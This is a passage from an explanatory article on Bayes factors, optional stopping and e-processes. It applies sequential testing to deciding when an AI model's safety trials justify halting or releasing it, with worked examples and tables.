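The z-values from successive looks are correlated because each look includes all the earlier data. With 25 patients per group at one look and 50 at the next, the correlation is √(25/50), about 0.71. In large samples, the z-values together follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve with one dimension for each look. The probability of stopping at the second look is the share of that distribution in which the first z-value is between its critical values and the second is outside its own. Standard software calculates that share directly.

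One worked example uses the design of the Low-PV trial, which tested a drug for a blood disorder called polycythaemia vera. The trial's investigators expected half the patients in the control group and three-quarters of those on the drug to respond, and they planned to analyse the results at about 25, 50 and 75 patients per group. With those assumptions and a Bayes factor threshold of 10, the formula gives critical values of 2.18, 2.18 and 2.30 for declaring that the drug works, and −0.38, 0.37 and 0.82 for declaring that it has no effect.

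The actual trial stopped at the second look under a conventional rule. The Bayes factor in favour of the drug was 9.2 at the first look and 27.9 at the second, so a threshold of 10 would also have stopped the trial at the second look. The planned design, with three looks and 75 patients per group, had between an 80% and a 90% chance of producing correct evidence under either hypothesis. To have a 90% chance of correctly concluding that the drug had no effect, the trial would have needed a maximum of 87 patients per group.

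Pawel and Held then varied the maximum trial size and the number of looks. The chance of misleading evidence stayed below 5% throughout. More looks raised the chance of correct evidence in small trials but lowered it once the maximum passed about 110 patients per group. A large trial will almost certainly have enough evidence by the end, so extra looks mainly add chances to stop early on a misleading run. Extra looks also make the trial shorter on average, and most of that reduction came from the first two or three looks.

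An AI developer faces the same trade-off. If the budget is generous, checking the results less often would make a release test slightly more accurate, but the test would use more trials. The better choice depends on how the burden of running more trials compares with the harm of a wrong decision.

The calculation is also much faster than simulation. *Bayes factor design analysis* has a companion example with 61 looks and a maximum of 100 people per group, which stops at a Bayes factor of 30 for an effect or 6 against one. Pawel and Held needed a few seconds for it, compared with about 20 minutes for simulation on the same computer, and the results almost matched:

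| | Simulation | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Real effect: correct evidence | 70.6% | 70.3% |
| Real effect: misleading evidence | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| No effect: correct evidence | 70.9% | 71.3% |
| No effect: misleading evidence | 0.6% | 0.5% |

More than a quarter of these experiments end with no decision, even with 61 looks.

A planner who is unsure which true value to assume can also average over a range of them. Pawel and Held did this for a repeat of an experiment on weight loss in rats, basing the range on the original data. The low dose had shown little effect, but the data didn't rule out a moderate one, so averaging over the range raised the chance of strong evidence for an effect to almost 10%.

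The normal approximation gets worse when failures are rare or trials are few, as they often are in safety tests. Pawel and Held say that such pass/fail data may still need simulation. Adding up binomial probabilities look by look, as in the first table of results above, avoids the approximation and is just as free of random error.

### The shape of the boundary

Critical z-values allow a Bayes factor rule to be compared with the rules used in clinical trials. Pocock's rule requires the same z-value at every look. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 rule requires a very high z-value at the first look and lowers it towards the ordinary cut-off at the last. The table compares both with the running example, with five looks and a 2.5% false positive rate for the two clinical rules. The z-value measures how far the model's failure rate is above 5%.

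| Trials so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Bayes factor of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 3.17 |
| 120 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 2.80 |
| 180 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 2.75 |
| 240 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 2.78 |
| 300 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 2.84 |

The Bayes factor boundary starts high and falls, like O'Brien and Fleming's, but rises again after about 180 trials. It reaches 3.83 by 1,000 trials, so even in a long test, a failure rate only slightly above 5% does not trigger a halt.

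The boundary has a different shape under other hypotheses. Pawel and Held found that a Bayes factor comparing "the effect is negative" with "the effect is positive" has an almost constant boundary, close to Pocock's. When one hypothesis is exactly zero and the other covers all positive values, the boundary rises from the start. Two developers could therefore announce the same threshold of 20 but have quite different stopping rules if they defined their hypotheses differently.

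### How it compares with other stopping rules

Schultzberg and Frånberg tested the practical effect of these shapes by simulating website experiments with up to 1,000 observations per group. They compared a Bayes factor threshold of 20 with O'Brien–Fleming rules and with an always-valid confidence sequence, which is a range of plausible values whose error guarantee holds at every look. The average lengths they report include only the experiments that detected a real improvement. The last column below also includes the experiments that missed it, counting each as 1,000 observations.

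| Rule | False wins | Improvements detected | Average length, detected only | Average length, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien–Fleming, 14 looks | 5.1% | 99.6% | 430 | 432 |
| O'Brien–Fleming, 21 looks | 5.2% | 99.7% | 421 | 423 |
| Confidence sequence | 1.3% | 95.5% | 392 | 419 |
| Bayes factor of 20 | 1.1% | 94.1% | 405 | 440 |

The Bayes factor rule is slightly slower than O'Brien–Fleming when the missed improvements are included, although it looks faster on the published averages, which leave them out. Schultzberg and Frånberg explain that it detects strong effects early but rarely detects marginal ones, because its boundary rises over time while O'Brien–Fleming's falls. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Bayes factor rule, since it produced about a fifth as many false wins as O'Brien–Fleming, and a lower threshold would have detected more improvements.

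They see its main advantage as flexibility, since the maximum length doesn't have to be set in advance. They also simulated a commercial rule that stops a test once the expected loss from choosing the wrong version is small. It needed only 85 observations per group on average, but when the versions were equally good, half the simulated tests ended with the new one declared better.

None of the rules in the table had a threshold for concluding that there was no improvement. A release test does have this second threshold, which accounts for most of the reduction in trials when the model is good. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's 2026 conference paper, *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, uses Wald's test to work out how many trials it takes to conclude that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less often than a set rate. When the model lacks the capability, the sequential test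 needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees. The running example gives a similar reduction for an acceptable model, about 44% after allowing for overshoot.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also examined published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims. A sequential test would need fewer trials, but still well over 10,000 on average for failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%.

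## What share of released models would be unsafe, and whether the stopping rule matters

The thresholds limit how often a test releases an unacceptable model. But people who use a released model care about how likely it is to be unacceptable given that it passed. That probability also depends on what share of the models tested are unacceptable.

### How the share depends on prior odds

In the running example, with a look after every trial and no maximum length, the test releases about 4.7% of unacceptable models and 96% of acceptable ones. Suppose developers used it on 10,000 models:

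| Prior odds, unacceptable to acceptable | Unacceptable models released | Acceptable models released | Share of released models that are unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 47 | 8,640 | 0.5% |
| 1 to 1 | 235 | 4,800 | 4.7% |
| 4 to 1 | 376 | 1,920 | 16% |
| 9 to 1 | 423 | 960 | 31% |

The false release rate is the same in every row, but the share of released models that are unacceptable ranges from one in 200 to almost one in three.

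The calculation is quicker with odds. A Bayes factor of exactly 1/20 favours "acceptable" by 20 to 1. If the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are also 20 to 1, so 1 in 21 models released at that value is unacceptable. If the prior odds are 4 to 1 for "unacceptable", the posterior odds are 20 to 4 for "acceptable", and 1 in 6 is unacceptable. Prior odds of 20 to 1 for "unacceptable" would cancel the evidence, and half the released models would be unacceptable. The shares in the table are slightly lower because the Bayes factor at release is usually a little below 1/20.

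In product testing, the corresponding figure is the false discovery rate, the share of apparent improvements that are not real. Schultzberg and Frånberg give this formula:

false discovery rate ≈ (1 − p)α ÷ [(1 − p)α + p(1 − β)]

Here p is the proportion of tested changes that have a real effect, α is the false positive rate, and 1 − β is the chance of detecting a real effect. If 30% of changes work, α is 5% and the test detects 85% of real effects, the result is 0.035 ÷ (0.035 + 0.255), or about 0.12. If a company launched every statistically significant change, about 12% of those launched would do nothing, even though the false positive rate is 5%.

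Releasing undecided models when the trial budget runs out raises the share of released models that are unacceptable. In the design with looks after 100, 200 and 300 trials, the test releases 1.7% of unacceptable models and 79.1% of acceptable ones, so at even prior odds 2.1% of released models are unacceptable. If every model still undecided after 300 trials is also released, the developer releases 17.3% of unacceptable models and 98.9% of acceptable ones, and the unacceptable share rises to 15%. At prior odds of 4 to 1 that a model is unacceptable, the share rises from 8% to 41%.

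Companies that run many product experiments can estimate the prior odds from their records. Schultzberg and Frånberg put the minimum at about 200 past experiments from the same programme. The records must include failures, since leaving them out makes almost every change look effective. AI developers release far fewer models than that, so they will have to set their prior odds largely by judgement, and a developer that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose favourable odds.

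### Whether stopping early distorts the odds

A developer who stops when the Bayes factor reaches 1/20 has chosen a moment when the evidence looked good, which raises the question of whether the evidence is still as strong as 20 to 1.

Rouder (2014) tested this by simulation in *Optional stopping*. He generated 20,000 experiments with no effect and 20,000 with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, each with ten observations. Among the experiments that ended with odds of about 3.5 to 1 for "no effect", 3,072 had no effect and 858 had one, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Odds are calibrated when they match the true proportions in this way.

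Rouder then let each experiment continue until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 in either direction or the experiment had 25 observations. Many more experiments ended with odds near 10 to 1, but the odds still matched the true proportions. They also matched when he stopped each experiment at the first p-value below 0.05, even though that rule raised the false positive rate of the p-value test from 5% to 11.5%.

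Deng, Lu and Chen (2016), in *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain*, proved that this holds for any stopping rule that uses only the results so far. In the running example, suppose a test ends on trial 84 with two failures. Each possible order of those results is 21 times as probable for an acceptable model as for an unacceptable one. The stopping rule determines which orders can end the test on trial 84, but it allows the same orders for both kinds of model. The total probability of those orders is therefore also 21 times as high for an acceptable model.

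The proof requires the developer to count every result and to decide when to stop without knowing later ones. Suppose the developer plans to check the evidence only once, after 300 trials, and finds it inconclusive. The developer then looks back through the log and notices that the Bayes factor was below 1/20 after trial 120. Releasing the model on that basis would break the rule, because the developer chose trial 120 after seeing the other 180 results.

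Calibration does not mean that the stopping rule has no effect on the share of wrong decisions. Deng and his co-authors simulated 100,000 experiments, half of them with a real effect, and declared an effect if the Bayes factor was at least 9. They compared one look after 100 observations with a look after every observation:

| | One look at the end | Stop as soon as the Bayes factor reaches 9 |
|---|---|---|
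| False positive rate | 1.8% | 6.0% |
| Real effects detected | 46.5% | 59.9% |
| Share of declared effects that are false | 3.7% | 9% |

With even prior odds and a Bayes factor threshold of 9, at most 10% of declared effects are false. When the data are tested only once, many experiments end with Bayes factors far above 9, so the actual share is much lower. With early stopping, most successful experiments end just past 9, so the share is close to 10%.

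The same thing happens with releases. If a developer first looks after 100 trials and the model has passed them all, the Bayes factor is about 1/220. A developer who looks after every trial would have released the same model on trial 56, with a Bayes factor just under 1/20. This is why, at even prior odds, 2.1% of released models are unacceptable in the design with three looks and 4.7% are with continuous checking. Neither share can exceed 1 in 21 as long as the developer releases only once the Bayes factor reaches the threshold, and the prior odds and both failure rates are right.

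### What the critics object to

In *Sunday Bayes*, a blog series on Bayesian papers, Etz drew this conclusion from Rouder's simulations: "Feel free to employ any stopping rule you wish." Several statisticians and psychologists accept the mathematics but think the conclusion goes too far.

Sanborn and Hills, in *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, agree that the Bayesian interpretation is correct under any stopping rule. They worry about how easily an experimenter can produce the desired result when neither hypothesis is exactly true. They simulated tests of whether a coin lands heads 75% or 25% of the time, using a fair coin. Each head multiplies the Bayes factor by 3 and each tail divides it by 3, so with a fair coin it rises and falls without settling. An experimenter who favoured either hypothesis and was willing to flip up to 100,000 times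 was almost certain to reach a Bayes factor of 10 to 1 in its favour. When the coin landed heads 55% of the time, an experimenter who favoured the 25% hypothesis still succeeded more than half the time, even though the 75% hypothesis was closer to the truth.

In the running example, the Bayes factor wanders in this way if a model fails about 7.2% of trials. The two-threshold rule would halt such a model about half the time and release it otherwise. A developer who ignored the halt threshold and kept testing would be certain to release it eventually.

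Rouder discusses a similar case, in which the hypotheses are a small positive effect and a small negative effect, but the true effect is zero. He accepts that stopping only for a positive result makes that result more likely, but replies that when both hypotheses are so wrong, the posterior odds "contain no useful information whatsoever". He also argues that the critics make a basic error by asking what happens if a particular hypothesis is true, when a Bayesian should ask how probable each hypothesis is given the data.

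That is a fair answer for a scientist deciding what to believe after an experiment. It is less satisfactory for a release rule, because the public has good reason to ask how often the rule would release an unacceptable model. A regulator who approves the rule before testing has no data to condition on.

de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, raise a different problem, which concerns the prior. (The published version, *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2020), has a milder title.) When a hypothesis covers many values, Rouder's simulations draw the true value from the same prior that the Bayes factor uses. The odds are then calibrated on average over that prior, but they can be wrong for any particular value.

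In the running example, suppose instead that "unacceptable" means a failure rate of either 10% or 20%, with equal prior weight on each. After 43 straight passes, the Bayes factor is 0.049 and the developer releases the model. Almost all of the remaining probability of "unacceptable" comes from the 10% rate, because a model that fails 20% of trials would hardly ever pass 43 in a row. If every unacceptable model that reaches the test actually fails 10% of the time, the evidence favors "acceptable" by only about 10 to 1. At even prior odds, 1 in 11 models released at that point would be unacceptable, rather than the 1 in 21 implied by the Bayes factor.

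De Heide and Grünwald demonstrated the problem using a standard test of whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat. When they drew the true effect from the test's default prior, the odds were calibrated with or without early stopping. They then fixed the true average at 1.3 metres with the new fertiliser, compared with 1 metre with the old one. With a fixed sample size, the odds were slightly off. When they stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, the stated odds were considerably higher than the true odds.

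They consider such checks necessary because few people believe their default priors. For corn that normally grows to 2 metres, the default prior in this test gives a more than 5% chance that a new fertiliser would raise the average height to 8 metres or more. For pass/fail data, Jeffreys' prior, a common default, makes a failure rate within one percentage point of 0% or 100% ten times as probable as one between 49% and 51%. De Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use this prior whether they would bet at the odds it implies, and most refused.

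Jeffreys' prior also depends on the stopping rule. With a fixed number of trials, it is an ordinary probability distribution. If the experimenter instead stops after a set number of successes, it is a different prior, whose total probability is infinite. A developer who used Jeffreys' prior would have to change it whenever the stopping rule changed, so the same test results could produce different Bayes factors. The developer can avoid this by writing down one prior before testing and keeping it regardless of when the test ends.

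Psychologists later confirmed Rouder's results without simulation by deriving the exact distribution of the Bayes factor in his two tests. Their derivation, like his simulations, averages over the prior, so it strengthens his case that the odds are calibrated but doesn't answer the objection that the prior may be wrong.

### Which guarantee a release commitment needs

Much of this dispute arises because people mean different things when they say that a Bayes factor "handles" optional stopping. Hendriksen and colleagues distinguish three meanings:

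- **Stopping-rule independence:** the same data give the same posterior odds, whatever made the experimenter stop.
- **Calibration:** among all the tests that end with odds of 20 to 1, the favoured hypothesis is true 20 times as often as the other.
- **Error control:** if the tested hypothesis is true, the probability of ever rejecting it stays below a stated limit.

Stopping-rule independence lets an outsider check a release decision from the test log without guessing the developer's intentions, but it does not show how often such decisions are wrong. Users can estimate what share of released models will be unacceptable from calibration, provided that the prior odds are right and any prior over failure rates is realistic.

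A commitment to halt or release mainly needs error control. Hendriksen and his co-authors regard the other two properties as sanity checks that may be enough for exploratory research. When a decision affects money or health, they expect most researchers to want error limits that hold for every distribution the tested hypothesis allows, not only on average over a prior. Ville's inequality provides such limits when the hypothesis fixes a single failure rate, but a range of rates requires more care.

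Deng and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion by considering the consequences of a mistake. They recommend controlling the false discovery rate when a company makes many small decisions and mainly cares about its overall record. When a single false positive could have very serious consequences, as in a clinical trial, they prefer to control the false positive rate. Releasing a dangerous AI model is much closer to the second case.

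Error control is also less vulnerable to disagreement about prior odds. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated tests in which the analyst assumed that half of all product changes work, or that only one in twenty does. Both assumptions made the stated posterior probabilities unreliable, but the false positive rate stayed within its limit. A developer and a regulator can likewise accept the same 5% limit on false releases even if they disagree about whether the model is likely to be safe. The developer should still publish the posterior odds for several prior odds, because even with a 5% false release rate, far more than 5% of released models may be unacceptable if most models that reach the test are.

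### Why a "95% probability of safety" can mislead

A commitment that requires a 95% probability of safety can satisfy stopping-rule independence and still control errors very poorly. In Schultzberg and Frånberg's simulated website experiments, a 95% probability threshold with a flat prior produced as many false positives as repeatedly checking an uncorrected p-value.

The two rules coincide because, under a flat prior, the posterior distribution of the true difference is normal, centred on the observed difference, with the standard error as its standard deviation. The probability that the new version is better is the area of that curve above zero, which equals 1 minus the one-sided p-value. A 95% probability therefore corresponds to a p-value of 0.05, or a z-value of 1.645, at every sample size.

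The calibration theorem does not help here because it averages over the prior. A flat prior spreads its weight over all possible differences and gives none to a difference of exactly zero, which is when false positives occur.

A similar problem can arise in a safety test. Suppose a developer considers all failure rates between 0% and 100% equally plausible and will release a model once there is a 95% probability that its rate is below 7.5%. The earliest possible release is after 38 straight passes. A model that fails exactly 7.5% of trials is just unacceptable, but it passes its first 38 trials 5.2% of the time. The error rate is therefore above 5% at the first opportunity to release, and every later look increases it. The stated 95% would be calibrated only if the models that reached the test had failure rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, in which case half of them would fail most of their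 trials.

A developer can safely use a posterior probability to decide on release if it corresponds to a fixed Bayes factor. With the two failure rates in the running example and even prior odds fixed in advance, a 95% probability of "acceptable" means posterior odds of 19 to 1. Releasing the model at that probability is the same as releasing it at a Bayes factor of 1/19, so the false release rate is at most 5.3%.

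## What happens when "acceptable" and "unacceptable" cover many failure rates

A safety commitment usually sets an upper limit on the failure rate rather than an exact value. If the limit is 5% of trials, a model that fails 1% is also acceptable. A hypothesis that covers many rates is composite, while one that fixes a single rate is simple. From here on, "acceptable" in the running example means any failure rate up to 5%, and "unacceptable" means any rate of 10% or more.

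### Averaging over a range can break the guarantee

Suppose the developer's prior treats all failure rates within each range as equally plausible, with acceptable rates running from 0% to 5% and unacceptable rates from 10% to 100%. The average probability of nine straight passes is then 80.3% for acceptable models and 3.9% for unacceptable ones. The Bayes factor is 0.048, just under 1/20, so the developer releases the model on trial 9.

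A model that fails exactly 10% of trials has a 38.7% chance of passing its first nine and being released. Another 7.9% of such models fail once between trials 2 and 9, pass every other trial, and are released on trial 23. The developer therefore releases at least 47% of these barely unacceptable models, although the threshold of 1/20 seemed to limit such releases to at most 5%.

The 5% limit still holds for a model drawn at random from the prior. Half of all unacceptable models under this prior fail more than 55% of their trials, and they almost never pass nine in a row. These models keep the average false release rate low, but a model that fails 10% of its trials is released more often than that average.

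Van der Pas and Grünwald call this weaker guarantee "robustness in prior expectation", and Hendriksen and colleagues call it "semi-frequentist". Van der Pas and Grünwald showed how it can fail by simulating the switch criterion, a modified Bayes factor, with a threshold of 20. The tested hypothesis was that the data had a variance of 1 and an unknown mean, with a prior for the mean centred on zero. The false rejection rate stayed within 5% when the true mean was zero, but quickly rose to about 15% when the true mean was 35, which is 3.5 standard deviations from the centre of the prior.

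### Why false releases are the bigger problem

Averaging also weakens the halt threshold, but much less in this example. If the model fails its first trial, the Bayes factor jumps to 22 and the developer halts. Within the first 11 trials, the developer wrongly halts about 7% of models whose failure rate is exactly 5%, which is above the 5% limit but far below 47%.

The difference comes from the widths of the ranges. The acceptable range spans only five percentage points, so every model in it has a failure rate fairly close to the edge. The unacceptable range spans ninety points, and an even prior gives most of its weight to models so bad that a few passes rule them out. Such models are also unlikely to reach a release test, because the developer would probably have noticed the problem earlier. The models that do reach it are more likely to be close to the boundary, where the averaged guarantee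 is weakest.

Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a similar asymmetry in product testing. Crossing their upper threshold rejects a single value, "no effect", so its error limit always holds. Crossing the lower threshold rejects a range of effects, so its limit holds only on average over the prior, and the error rate can exceed it when the effect is small. A company loses very little by missing a tiny improvement to its website, but an AI developer that makes the corresponding mistake releases a model that is slightly too dangerous.

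### Comparing the edges of the ranges

For pass/fail trials, the repair is to compare the two rates at the inner edges of the ranges, 5% and 10%. This is the Bayes factor that the running example has used all along. Each failure multiplies it by 2 and each pass by 0.947, so for a model with true failure rate p the average multiplier is:

2p + 0.947(1 − p) = 0.947 + 1.053p

This equals 1 when p is 5% and is smaller for any lower rate. The developer uses the inverse to decide on release. Its average multiplier is 1.056 − 0.556p, which equals 1 when p is 10% and is smaller for any higher rate.

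| True failure rate | Average multiplier, Bayes factor | Average multiplier, inverse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.958 | 1.050 |
| 3% | 0.979 | 1.039 |
| 5% | 1 | 1.028 |
| 7% | 1.021 | 1.017 |
| 10% | 1.053 | 1 |
| 15% | 1.105 | 0.972 |
| 20% | 1.158 | 0.944 |

With an average multiplier below 1, the gambler loses on average, and Ville's inequality still applies because it only requires that the gambler doesn't gain on average. Therefore, regardless of any prior, the probability of a false halt is at most 5% for every failure rate up to 5%, and the probability of a false release is at most 5% for every failure rate of 10% or more.

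The error rates fall quickly as a model's failure rate moves from the edge of the acceptable or unacceptable range further into it. By Wald's approximation, the developer halts about 0.1% of models that fail 3% of trials and releases about 0.7% of models that fail 12%.

### Models between the two ranges

At a failure rate of 7%, both average multipliers in the table are above 1, so neither guarantee applies. A diffusion approximation, which treats the log Bayes factor as a continuous random path, can be used to estimate what happens to such a model.

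Each trial changes the log Bayes factor by an average of 0.07 × 0.693 − 0.93 × 0.054 = −0.00176, with a variance of 0.0363. The path starts at 0 and ends at +3.00 for a halt or −3.00 for a release. The probability of a release is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2 × 0.00176 × 3.00 ÷ 0.0363)) ≈ 0.57

The path ends at an average of 3.00 × (0.43 − 0.57), or about −0.43. Dividing this by the average step gives about 245 trials. Allowing for overshoot raises both figures slightly.

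So the developer releases a model that fails 7% of trials a little more often than not. Wald's approximation gives the release probability at other rates:

| True failure rate | Probability of release |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 6% | 83% |
| 7% | 57% |
| 8% | 29% |
| 9% | 12% |
| 10% | 5% |

Releasing a model with a failure rate between 5% and 10% doesn't count as an error, because neither hypothesis covers those rates. A developer could truthfully advertise a 5% limit on false releases and still release most of the models that fail 7% of trials. If 7% is too dangerous, the unacceptable range has to start there. With thresholds of 20 and 1/20, the test would then take an average of about 720 trials for a model at 7% and 800 for a model at 5%. When the unacceptable range starts at 10%, the averages are 131 for a model at 10% and 162 for a model at 5%. Some gap between the ranges has to remain,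 because if their edges were the same rate, the Bayes factor would stay at 1 and never reach either threshold.

### E-processes

Comparing the edges of the two ranges works because a higher failure rate always makes failures more probable. Other composite hypotheses are harder to test, and statisticians have developed a more general tool for them.

An e-variable is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution that the tested hypothesis allows. An e-process is a version updated after each result, and its expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester stops, provided the decision to stop uses only the results so far. As with a test martingale, the probability that it ever reaches k is therefore at most 1/k. An averaged Bayes factor satisfies the limit on expected value when averaged over the prior, while an e-process must satisfy it for every failure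 rate in the range.

*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* explains the idea with parallel games. To test "the failure rate is at least 10%", a gambler plays one game against a rate of 10%, another against 11%, and so on through the range. The gambler's score is the least money they hold in any of these games. If the true rate is 14%, the gambler can't expect to profit in the game against 14%, and the score can never exceed the money in that game.

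A test martingale has to be a fair bet at every step under the tested hypothesis, which can be too strict when the hypothesis is very broad. For example, no test martingale can detect departures from the log-concave family, a large set of single-peaked distributions that includes the normal distribution. *A Sequential Test for Log-Concavity* (2023) constructs an e-process that can detect them.

### Universal inference

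Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, give a recipe that works for almost any composite hypothesis. In its sequential form, the tester predicts each result from the earlier ones and then calculates:

(product of the probabilities that the predictions gave to the actual results) ÷ (highest probability that any rate in the tested range gives to all the results)

The tester rejects the hypothesis when this ratio exceeds k, and the error rate is at most 1/k. If the hypothesis is true, the true rate is somewhere in the tested range. Replacing the denominator with the probability of the results at that true rate gives a test martingale, because each prediction uses only earlier results. The original denominator is the highest probability in the range, so the original ratio is never larger than the martingale and can't reach k more often.

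The predictions must not use the results they are predicting. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) compares breaking this rule to overfitting in machine learning. The method fits the tested hypothesis to the same data used to judge it, but judges the alternative only on data that were not used to fit it.

Suppose the developer in the running example skips this precaution. They divide the highest probability that any acceptable rate gives to the results by the highest that any unacceptable rate gives, and release the model when the ratio reaches 20. After 29 straight passes, the best-fitting acceptable rate is 0% and the best-fitting unacceptable rate is 10%, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.9²⁹, or about 21. A model that fails 10% of trials passes the first 29 in a row 4.7% of the time. Another 0.9% of such models fail once in the first 29 trials and are released on trial 56. By then the false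 release rate is above 5%, and later releases raise it further.

A variant of universal inference replaces the predictions with an average over a prior but still uses the best-fitting rate for the tested hypothesis. With an even prior on acceptable rates from 0% to 5%, the developer could release a model after 36 straight passes. A model that fails 10% of trials has a 2.3% chance of passing 36 in a row, and the total false release rate stays within 5% for every failure rate from 10% up. Averaging over both ranges allowed a release after nine passes, and comparing the edges requires 56. The variant needs fewer passes than the edge comparison because its prior includes rates close to zero, which make a long run of passes more likely than a 5% rate does.

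Universal inference can be slow to detect a false hypothesis. Wasserman and colleagues simulated a test of whether 200 observations came from one bell curve or a mixture of two. They allowed a 10% error rate, but the actual rate was close to zero, and the test detected mixtures less often than a rival method that simulates new data from the fitted model. They describe the lower detection rate as a trade-off for a guaranteed error rate, which the rival method lacked.

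### Growth-rate-optimal e-values

Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, look for the e-variable that builds evidence fastest, because one can meet the guarantee and still be useless. For example, an e-variable that always equals 1 is valid but never provides evidence. Another valid one equals 20 when a p-value is at most 0.05 and 0 otherwise, but e-values from successive data are multiplied together, so after a single 0 the product stays at 0 regardless of later data.

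They therefore measure an e-variable by its growth rate, the expected value of its logarithm when the alternative is true. They use the logarithm because e-values from successive batches multiply, so the average log determines how fast a gambler's money grows if they reinvest everything. When the alternative covers a range of failure rates, they choose the e-variable with the highest worst-case growth rate over that range.

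Their main theorem shows that the best e-variable is usually a Bayes factor with matched priors. The tester can choose any prior for the alternative, but the tested hypothesis must then use the prior that brings its averaged distribution as close as possible to the alternative's. This construction is called the reverse information projection. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects how quickly a tester could use data to tell two distributions apart.

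In a release test, the tested hypothesis is a failure rate of at least 10%, and the alternative is a rate of at most 5%. The matched prior puts all its weight on 10%, the unacceptable rate closest to the acceptable range. If the tester also wants the fastest growth in the worst case, the alternative's prior goes entirely on 5%, which gives the edge comparison. The same reasoning applies to halting. The log Bayes factor grows on average by 0.021 per trial when the true rate is 10% and by 0.058 when it is 15%, so growth is slowest at the edge.

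Finding the matched prior is often much harder than finding the best-fitting member of the tested range, which is all that universal inference requires, so universal inference applies more widely. *Safe Testing* gives numerical methods for finding the matched prior in some cases. Most standard statistical families lack a geometric property that makes the search easier, but *Optimal E-Values for Exponential Families* (2024) identifies pass/fail data as an exception. When the matched prior gives a full e-process, that process is always at least as large as the one from universal inference. In the release test with an even prior on 0% to 5%, the two are equal whenever the observed failure rate is below 10%. Every release happens below that rate, so both methods release a model on the same trial.

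### Which Bayes factors are e-processes

A Bayes factor can be an e-process against one hypothesis and not against the other, so a developer has to check each threshold separately.

| How the Bayes factor treats the tested hypothesis | Is it an e-process? |
|---|---|
| A single failure rate | Yes, with any prior on the alternative |
| A range, represented by the edge nearest the alternative | Yes, for pass/fail trials, with any prior on rates beyond that edge |
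| A range, averaged over a convenient prior | Usually not |
| A range, averaged over the matched prior | Valid for a batch of fixed size, and sometimes an e-process |
| An unknown scale shared by both hypotheses, with a suitable prior | Yes, if the stopping rule ignores the scale |

The fourth row applies to comparing an old model with a new one, where the tested hypothesis is that both have the same failure rate, whatever that rate is. Grünwald and colleagues found that e-values built from one observation at a time are useless here because they always equal 1. A developer can instead calculate an e-value for each batch of trials and multiply the results, deciding after every batch whether to continue. This method doesn't cover stopping partway through a batch. *E-values for k-Sample Tests With Exponential Families* (2023) applies the same theorem to comparisons of several groups.

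The last row describes Jeffreys' version of the t-test, a test of whether the mean of normally distributed measurements is zero when their standard deviation, σ, is unknown. The standard deviation is a nuisance parameter, meaning that it affects the data under both hypotheses but isn't being tested. Jeffreys gave it the same prior under both hypotheses, with weight proportional to 1/σ. This prior isn't an ordinary probability distribution because its total weight is infinite.

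The Bayes factor still works because it depends only on the relative sizes of the measurements, so dividing them all by the size of the first one doesn't change it. If the true mean is zero, the rescaled data have the same distribution for every σ, so the composite hypothesis behaves like a simple one. Hendriksen and colleagues prove that the error limit then holds for every σ, as long as the stopping rule also depends only on relative sizes. This allows stopping when the Bayes factor reaches 20 but rules out stopping when the sum of the squared measurements reaches 20, because that sum depends on the units.

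De Heide and Grünwald found that this was the only kind of default prior they studied whose odds stayed calibrated at each fixed parameter value under early stopping. Such a prior could be useful for a safety test that records a continuous score, but it doesn't help with failure rates, because passes and failures have no scale to divide out.

### What a bad prior on the alternative costs

A developer can choose any prior on the alternative without weakening the guarantee. In a release test against a failure rate of 10%, a bet on any lower rate is fair when the true rate is 10% and loses money on average when the true rate is higher. Splitting the money between several such bets doesn't change that. The prior describes how the gambler divides the stake between the bets, so it doesn't have to match anyone's beliefs about the failure rate.

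A bad choice does make testing take longer. Suppose the developer expects a very safe model and uses a failure rate of 1% to calculate the evidence for release. Each pass multiplies that evidence by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and each failure divides it by 10. For a model that fails 10% of trials, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, so the false release rate is still at most 5%.

The table shows the average number of trials before release for this bet and two others, with no halt threshold and ignoring overshoot.

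| Release evidence bets on | Model that fails 1% | Model that fails 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64 | 179 |
| 1% | 42 | released only 53% of the time |
| half on each | at most 52 | at most 221 |

Betting on a 1% failure rate saves 22 trials if the model is that safe. A model that fails 5% of trials is also acceptable, but the evidence from this bet then shrinks on average, and the developer never releases nearly half of such models. Splitting the bet evenly between two failure rates avoids this. The combined evidence is always at least half the evidence from the better bet, so it reaches the threshold of 20 by the time the better bet's evidence reaches 40.

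Such a prior requires tracking two numbers, because the evidence for release, measured from the 10% boundary, is no longer the inverse of the evidence for halting, measured from the 5% boundary. If the hypotheses are single failure rates of 5% and 10%, one Bayes factor measures the evidence for both decisions, which makes the commitment easier to check.

When a prior is spread over a continuous range, a larger sample needs a result more standard errors from the tested value to reach the same Bayes factor. *Safe Testing* gives the example of testing whether the mean of normal data is zero, with a standard normal prior on the alternative. To reach a Bayes factor of 20, the sample mean must be about 3.3 standard errors from zero after 100 observations and 3.9 after 10,000. An e-value tuned to a preset sample size needs about 2.7, and a single conventional test at the 5% level needs 1.96. In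 large samples, the switch criterion that van der Pas and Grünwald studied can detect smaller effects than an ordinary Bayes factor, and it keeps the same error limit when the tested hypothesis specifies a single distribution.

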